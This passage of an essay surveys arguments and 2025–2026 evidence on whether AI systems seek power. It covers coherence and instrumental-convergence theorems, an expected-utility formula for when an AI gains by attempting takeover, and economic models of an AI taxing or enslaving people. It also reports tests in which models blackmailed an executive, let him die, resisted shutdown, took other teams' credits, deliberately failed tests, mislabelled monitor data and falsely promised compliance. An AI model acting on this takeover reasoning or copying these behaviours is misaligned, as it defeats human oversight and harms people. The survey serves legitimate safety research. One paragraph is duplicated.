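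A weaker version of the coherence argument survives these objections. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence arguments point to a pressure towards goal-directedness but don't guarantee it. An AI has a reason to fix its inconsistencies if it already cares about outcomes, notices that the inconsistencies lead to worse ones, and can change itself. The strength of that reason depends on how much the AI loses through its inconsistencies and how much it would take to fix them. For example, an agent that lost £3 a year to a money pump would be foolish to spend £100 on repairing its preferences.

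The repair might also fail. In her 2022 essay, Grace imagines an agent with the same circular preferences about apples, bananas and pears that also likes oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. But it now prefers bananas to oranges, and it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are as circular as before. Grace suspects that most repairs would go better than this, but thinks nobody knows how fast the pressure would work or how much goal-directedness it takes to be dangerous.

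### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If advanced AI were single-minded, it should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

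Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12, as if it were aiming at the wrong number, has an average squared error of 4. All of that error comes from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, as if it were aiming at 10 and missing at random, also has an average squared error of 4. But its average answer is correct, so all its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

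Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was not just because harder tasks take longer, since the same pattern appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

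Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were not always more consistent. The larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be slightly less consistent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

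Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against assuming that every capable system is close to a maximiser. But inconsistent mistakes don't show that a system has no goal, just as a chess player who blunders in a different way each game is still trying to win.

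The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not pointed the models at a significantly wrong target. They worry that when training does set a wrong target, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. The broken-promise test created a mismatch of that kind. Among the copies that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, error-incoherence was 60% for the early checkpoint and 13% for the late one, using the same formula and counting a kept promise as 0 and a broken one as 1. In that test, more training made the misbehaviour both more common and more consistent.

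Agents can also correct their own mistakes. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't repeat an action and average the results, but it can check its work. If it has a 5% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each of 50 steps, it will finish about 8% of the time. If checking reduces that chance to 1%, it will finish about 61% of the time. Companies that want agents to work alone for months have to make improvements like this, which would help an agent pursue a bad goal as much as a good one.

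## Do most goals give an agent reason to seek power?

An AI with a strange goal, such as Bostrom's example of counting grains of sand, might still be harmless. The argument that such an AI would cause a catastrophe usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and other sources of power help with almost any goal.

In its weak form, this thesis implies only that most agents would find power useful. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would seize power at humanity's expense, which doesn't follow from the weak form. For example, Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

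Bostrom allows for many cases in which the usual means to a goal aren't worth pursuing. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent might change its final goals, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others would trust it.

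Bostrom's case for unlimited resource-gathering is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. With advanced enough technology, it could launch one self-copying spacecraft and eventually collect resources from other galaxies, using only the resources needed for that launch. He accepts that an agent without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes.

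In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject one of Bostrom's candidates. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to neglect. That seems right about an agent whose goal has already changed. But an agent that learns on Monday that its developers will retrain it on Tuesday still has its old goal on Monday, and resisting may be the best way to achieve it.

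### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. In one of their examples, an agent stands at a junction and has three choices:

- It can shut down, in which case it stays off for ever.
- It can go into the left-hand room, which has two positions. It can stay in one of them for as long as it likes, but it can only visit the other briefly before going back.
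- It can go into the right-hand room, which also has two positions, and stay in either.

The agent can never return to the junction. A reward function gives each position a number for how good it is to be there, and the agent always finds the best plan for its reward function.

Suppose being shut down is worth 3 to an agent, each position in the left-hand room is worth 2, and each position in the right-hand room is worth 1. The agent would shut itself down. If the 3 and one of the 1s changed places, it would go right. Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging the same numbers among the positions. They say that "most" reward functions favour one choice over another if, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many arrangements favour the first choice as the second.

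Turner and his colleagues proved that, for an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is best in at least half of the possible arrangements of rewards. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The agent can stay forever in any of four positions: switched off, one on the left and two on the right. Whenever shutdown alone has the highest reward, swapping that reward with any of the other three gives an arrangement in which shutdown is no longer best. Shutdown can therefore be the only best choice in at most a quarter of the arrangements.

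Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- s is the position.
- V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it plans perfectly.
- R(s) is the reward for being at s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer change where it is.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A reward one step later counts γ times as much.
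- The average covers all the reward functions that the agent might have.

For a very patient agent, power is roughly the average reward it can secure in the long run. The table assumes that each position's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Choice | Power | Share of reward functions for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

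The agent is more likely to choose a position with more power, though the effect is modest with so few positions. The effect should be much larger in a game such as Pac-Man, where a player can reach thousands of situations while alive and none after dying. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

Gaining power can also be a waste of time. A law degree makes more careers possible, but it would only delay someone who wants to be a baker. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case, a map on which one route leads to three destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives more power (0.75 against 0.67) but is the better choice for only a third of random reward functions.

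These theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the agent plans perfectly, knows exactly what situation it is in, and lives in a world with a finite number of situations. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) relaxes the first assumption and finds similar tendencies in many imperfect ways of making decisions. The example also doesn't show the agent harming anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, and they acknowledge that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

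### Random agents and decision trees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general defence of the idea. He describes an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or something happens by chance, and in which every path ends in an outcome. By planning its choices, the agent selects a lottery, a set of probabilities for the outcomes. An agent with more power can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

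Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are randomly generated. He assumes that the random process doesn't favour any outcome over another, that any pattern of likes and dislikes is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks which of two situations the agent would choose if one gave it more power, under several definitions of "more power".

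| Definition | Example of gaining power | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: the agent keeps every lottery it had and gains others | A choice of tea or coffee, where before there was only tea | Probably chooses more power |
| Interiority: the agent can improve on its old lotteries in every direction | Before, a one-in-three chance of each of three drinks; now, the ability to raise any one of them to one in two | Always chooses more power |
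| Permuted inclusion: the agent's new set of lotteries would include the old one if some outcomes changed places | A choice of tea or coffee, where before there was only juice | Is at least as likely to choose more power as less |

The results in the last column are Tarsney's Propositions 1 to 3. In the first example, an agent that prefers coffee will choose the longer menu. An agent that prefers tea will get tea either way, so it picks a menu at random. A randomly chosen agent therefore picks the longer menu 75% of the time. In the second example, every agent can make its favourite drink more likely, so they all choose more power.

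Permuted inclusion is the most flexible of these definitions, but it predicts the least. For example, suppose one branch of a tree gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the first branch's lottery into one of the second's, so the second branch gives more power by this definition. But an agent will take the first branch if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. Tarsney also proves that a random agent is more likely to choose power under a stricter definition, which combines permutation with interiority.

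Several of Bostrom's examples follow from the simpler definitions. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so, with a little idealisation, it can choose every lottery it would have had if destroyed, and usually others too. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem in the 1960s. If power would improve an agent's prospects, the agent should also accept at least a small risk to get it.

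But Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

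Suppose an agent can choose between two situations, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest does better in the first situation, because it can rule out the outcome it hates, which would still have a 1/6 chance in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better in the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't tell which situation gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

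The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation could be better for an agent, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence would be a better guide to the behavior of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It might be a relatively poor guide to an AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life.

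One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when people want different things and won't give way.

### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with random desires, but finds much less reason for it to seek power. The superintelligence tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. One reason is that some of an agent's desires could be satisfied even if it no longer existed.

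Even the tendencies Gallow does find could be weak. He calls an agent "biased" towards one of N options whenever it chooses that option with a probability above 1/N. An agent with 1,000 options could be twice as likely as chance to choose one of them and still choose it only once in 500 decisions.

Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about survival, but Tarsney's result depends on survival having no downside for the agent. In practice, an AI might have to fight whoever was about to switch it off, and an agent with random goals might dislike the fight more than being switched off. Seizing power from humanity would also rule out some outcomes, such as those in which AI and people never come into conflict, so a takeover would not increase an AI's power under either of Tarsney's first two definitions, unless perhaps the AI could gain nearly absolute power and recreate almost anything it had given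 up. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

On the other hand, Gallow's random desires may give an agent less reason to seek resources than real goals would. In his model, how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. Real goals usually have more of a pattern. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips would probably like one with 1,001 at least as much, so it has a reason to want more steel.

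Thorstad criticises the theorem of Turner and colleagues in three ways. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to disempower anyone. It might want to stay on so that it can save whales. Resistance to shutdown would matter a great deal if an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't explain why an AI would try.

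In his second objection, he imagines that developers replace the single "off" position with Dreamland, a huge network of positions that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 1,000 positions in which the agent could stay, then by the reasoning behind the earlier table, more than 99% of random agents would go there. Either developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these positions are much the same and treat them like one. In the second case, the number of positions is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

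Finally, Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by rearranging their goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have become someone who likes robbing old ladies. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. An AI's training might likewise make some goals far more likely than others.

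Part of Tarsney's defence withstands this criticism. Inclusion and interiority don't depend on counting outcomes, so adding thousands of ways to count sheep doesn't make Dreamland more powerful than the other choices by those definitions. But permuted inclusion treats all outcomes as interchangeable, so it has the same problem with Dreamland as the original theorem.

Tarsney has no answer to the objection about training. He writes that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and that these systems might predictably be averse to seeking power. The theorems describe what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but developers choose what to train a system on and can watch how it behaves. The training may still go wrong, but to predict the results we would need to know which mistakes are common in training, and we can't learn that by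 counting all possible goals.

### When seizing power is worth the risk

An agent that would like more power also has to consider what it could lose by trying to get it. If it maximises expected utility, it gains by trying when:

p·W + (1 − p)·F > C

- p is its chance of success.
- W is the value it places on winning, including anything it would dislike about how it won.
- F is the value of trying and failing, which might mean that people shut it down or retrain it.
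- C is the value of complying, or carrying on within the limits that people have set.

| Agent | W | F | C | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly satisfied | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | More than 90% |
| Badly off | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | More than 20% |
| Badly off, with more to lose if it fails | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | More than 60% |
| Badly off, but strongly averse to taking over | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | It never tries |

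Bostrom's thesis is mostly about W. Even if power would help with every possible goal, an agent could still have good reason to comply because its chance of success was low or it was already getting most of what it wanted. The last agent in the table, like Thorstad with his bank, would refuse even if success were certain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can want power without wanting to destroy its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them.

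Short-term goals usually make a takeover less attractive. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 but takes ten years to pay off, a failed one is worth 0, and complying is worth 0.2 now. If an agent values each year at 70% of the year before, success is worth only 0.7^10, or about 0.03, today. That is less than complying is worth, so the agent shouldn't try even if success were guaranteed. An agent that values each year at 99% of the year before should try if its chance of success is above about 22%.

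Goals that are easy to satisfy also weaken the reason to seek power, but less reliably. An AI that wants to make 32 paperclips can do so without taking over, so C is already close to 1. But Bostrom notes that an expected utility maximiser could never be completely certain that it had made exactly 32. It might keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. If complying were worth 0.999, the AI would gain from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.9%. That requirement would deter nearly any AI that people could still resist, but perhaps not one that was overwhelmingly powerful.

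By this rule, people could change an AI's incentives without changing its goals. They could lower p by tightly controlling its access to computers and money, or raise C by letting it achieve some of what it wants. They could also accidentally strengthen its incentive to seek power. If an AI expects its developers to replace its goals tomorrow whatever it does, complying may be worth almost as little to it as trying to gain power and failing. Even a small chance of success might then be enough to make it try.

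### Trading with a stronger AI

A powerful AI might not have to choose between complying and taking everything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies economists' models of bandits and autocrats to an AI that wants resources and places no value on human welfare. His example is an AI that needs zinc for paperclips, in a world where people own the zinc. He considers four situations, from best to worst for people:

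- **People can punish the AI.** It trades, provided that people would lose more by letting it steal than by punishing it. Otherwise, the threat isn't believable and the AI steals.
- **The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals.** People can move their production to a different AI's territory if their own AI takes too much. A patient AI therefore skims off some of the zinc and leaves enough to keep them from moving.
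- **The AI has no rivals and people can't leave.** A patient AI taxes them, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much in future.
- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People can produce just enough to live on, so that there is little to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. If not, it ignores them.

In the third situation, the AI prefers taxing to stealing when:

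δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T is what it could collect in tax every year. The discount factor δ measures patience, as γ did earlier. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67, which means it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. The same formula covers skimming in the second situation.

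Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could make backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire. Once an AI has power over people, impatience makes it more likely to take everything at once. The earlier case for short-term goals applies to an AI that doesn't yet have power, because it is less likely to spend years pursuing power if it cares only about the near future.

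Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But he acknowledges that even without that outcome, the AI in the third situation might enslave people and treat them only as well as needed to keep them productive. Permanent rule by such an AI would be disempowerment by the definition used here.

The model also limits what the AI can do. In the first situation, the AI can trade or steal, but it can't attack people's ability to punish it. A real AI that traded only because it feared punishment would have a reason to look for ways to remove the threat.

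The most important assumption is that the AI needs people to keep producing. Suppose it could run the seized mines with its own robots and get 50 a year instead of 10. Then s would be higher than T, and the formula would require δ to be at least 60/50, or 1.2. Since δ can't be higher than 1, even the most patient AI would take everything. Thompson replies that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than routine work, so it would gain by leaving that work to people. That is a good reason for it to trade while computing power and robots are scarce, but a much weaker one if it can easily build more of both, because people also take up land and energy that it could use for something else. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them because tractors did the work more cheaply and didn't need land to grow feed.

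## How do current models behave when power is within reach?

Current AI models rarely get the chance to gain much power, so researchers test them in invented situations where they could. In most of these tests, a model can break a rule to keep running, keep its access to computers or get more resources. Counting how often models do this is easier than working out why. A model might resist shutdown because it wants to finish its work, because it misunderstood its instructions, or because it is acting out a story.

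### Blackmail

In the best-known of these experiments, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans.

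The researchers then removed these pressures to see which mattered. Most models still sometimes resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement system would have shared their priorities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval*, a later set of tests, that a conflict of goals alone was also enough to make models leak confidential documents in a related scenario. Blackmail almost disappeared when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, so the models were not simply using any secret they found.

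In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Fortune (2025) reports that most models would let the executive die when they faced both pressures. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, DeepSeek-R1 canceled the alert 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. It may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make it look safer in tests than it is. But the researchers didn't control which runs produced which statement, so something else about those runs might explain the difference.

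### Refusing to stop

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

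Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the original instructions were ambiguous, because they told the models to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. The team told three models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply. None of them then resisted shutdown, even when told that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

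Schlatter and colleagues largely agree that unfinished work caused the resistance. This is a good argument against a survival instinct, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. Like Bostrom's sand-counter, these models apparently avoided shutdown to finish a task. A clear instruction nearly always stopped them, which is more reassuring, but developers can write such an instruction only for conflicts they have thought of.

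Thorstad gives other reasons not to conclude much from the study. It covered only one task, in which nothing harmful depended on the shutdown. Only Grok 4 often resisted when directly told to comply. He thinks most of the results for the other 12 models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *ShutdownMod*. In 63,000 tests, they interrupted seven models at different points in recorded programming jobs, using six kinds of message telling them to stop. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests on the three sets of jobs.

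Some models carried on even after confirming the signature. Others seemed to misunderstand the request. Kimi K3, for example, hurried to finish when warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop.

In earlier runs, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read, to see whether an outsider could stop them. The table covers the set of jobs with the highest overall rate of non-compliance.

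| Model | Ignored or delayed a request it could check | Ignored or delayed a request it could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
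| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 appeared to resist requests when it had no way to check them. When it could check, it ignored or delayed at most 0.1% of requests on any of the three sets of jobs, and it fell for only one fake request. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be sensible caution about instructions a model can't verify. That doesn't explain Qwen's 11.7%, since Qwen could have checked and often didn't.

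### Breaking rules to finish a job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models break rules because doing so is useful. The researchers gave ten models seven tasks like those of a remote office assistant. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. The approved route was to cut usage or ask for an extension, and the shortcut was to take another team's credits without permission. Other shortcuts included using an account with more privileges and disabling shutdown controls.

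Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. The researchers varied the conditions to see what made shortcuts more likely.

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden but useful, with the approved route blocked | 37 of 210 |
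| Permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |

When the approved route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative. When models had permission to take the shortcut, they took it far more often if it helped, so they seem to have taken the extra resources or access because it was useful, not for its own sake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of a coherent plan against users' interests.

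### Decisions about the agent itself

Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates when models had to make decisions about their own future. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In one, an AI in a hospital pharmacy had to report that its own dose checks were faulty, which would get it switched off. Models showed some form of self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In about 18% of all runs, the model showed self-preservation and the step its user needed never happened.

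The definition is broad enough to include a model that protests and then complies, and one that hands the decision back to the person who delegated it. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its cases, which many employers would call good judgment. But about half of all cases received the highest severity rating, for defeating or refusing the request. In 35% of cases, the model promised to take the required step and never did, so anyone who read only the conversation would have thought it had agreed.

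Models blocked the required step 24% of the time when they faced permanent deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restrictions. They showed self-preservation most often when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios in which the model did the same job but different things were at stake.

| Situation | Rate | Comparison |
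|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling examples for a lie detector that will monitor the model itself | 21% | 7% when it will monitor another AI or a person |
| Deliberately failing a test when a high score means replacement and deletion | 24% | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
| Resisting an instruction to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% | 54% when the memory also holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes |
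| Resisting a cost cut that would remove the model | 51% | 64% when the cut would remove an ordinary tool |

The first two comparisons are some of the best evidence that models sometimes act to protect themselves. The other two suggest that much of what looks like self-preservation is the model protecting work or people it is supposed to help.

The rates depend heavily on the test, so no single number describes how much Gemini 3.1 Pro seeks power. It showed self-preservation in 64% of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios and took shortcuts in 16.7% of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, but it ignored or delayed at most 1.1% of the shutdown requests that it could check.

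### Do more capable models behave better?

In the 2025 maths experiment, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. More recent results mostly show the opposite. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of self-preservation, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, had one of the highest, at 61%. Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

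*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models judge the same upgrade differently when they are the model being replaced. Most did, especially when the new model was only slightly better. A Claude Sonnet model had the lowest rate of bias, 3.5%, and scored 83.4% on a difficult science test. Other models with similar science scores had rates of about 40% to 50%, so high capability doesn't guarantee either high or low bias.

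Anthropic's assessments fit the more encouraging pattern. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. It found the alignment of the powerful Mythos 5 roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. However, Anthropic is judging its own products, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it would in use.

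Training can greatly change the rates within a single model. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives models 76 written scenarios. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), these cover six kinds of behaviour, including a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another model judges whether each answer proposes or endorses the behaviour.

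Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran this benchmark on 16 saved versions of the open model Olmo 3. The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on which of two answers people prefer. It reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Testing only the early versions would have suggested that reinforcement learning makes models seek power, and the rise would not have appeared in a comparison of just the first and last.

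The exact figures are unreliable, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and 55% at the peak. InstrumentalEval also measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. Still, the fall is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues saw o3 become more inclined to please its grader as training went on, so the effect probably depends on the model and what its training rewards.

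Newer and more capable models tend to behave better in these tests, though not always. Safety training is a likely reason, but companies usually improve capability and safety training together, so comparing their models can't separate the two effects.

### Incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks behaved in limited internal use. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, so it paused access and used those failures to design better tests.

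OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This shows that developers can fail to contain a model, but it is only weak evidence of power-seeking, because a model might go online just to look up an answer for its current task. The evidence would be much stronger if a model kept its access for use after the task or used it to escape its developers' control.

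### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

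Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, see similar mistakes in AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model.

Another problem is that some studies lack controls. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when told to, and the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities. But the models could have just been following instructions.

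Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived scenarios. The blackmail story put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. They suspect that the cover story makes some results seem frightening. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver between them, and people wouldn't consider that a threat to humanity.

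Finally, they criticise researchers who describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm. A model might be playing a part, just as an actor can play a convincing gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

One reply is that whether a model is playing a part may not matter for safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that only plays a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm once it has tools. LawAI defends explaining the blackmail by the threat and the incentives it created, without claiming that models have true intentions or experiences. Both replies are reasonable, but the actor comparison still matters for predicting what models will do, because a model that plays a part in one story may not play it in ordinary work.

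People who worry about catastrophe could argue that a single alarming example is enough to justify precautions. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the seriousness of a risk shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for it, and that weak studies could damage the field's credibility. They accept that AI's abilities, unlike those of chimpanzees, are improving quickly, so researchers sometimes have good reason to publish early.

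The complaint about controls never applied to every study. The blackmail experiment included runs without the threat or the conflict, and Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise the controls in another Anthropic experiment. The complaint applies even less to the 2026 tests, which compare closely matched conditions over thousands of runs. The complaint about contrived scenarios has held up better. Biyani and colleagues used recordings of real programming sessions, but Zhang and colleagues had another AI play the human, who stays silent after handing over the decision.

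*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the experiment.

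### A more convincing test

A convincing test would give models ordinary work, with real tools and consequences that seem real, and let them gain something useful well beyond the current task, such as lasting access to more computers. It would also give them many unrelated goals, because a model that resists shutdown while solving maths problems is only one example.

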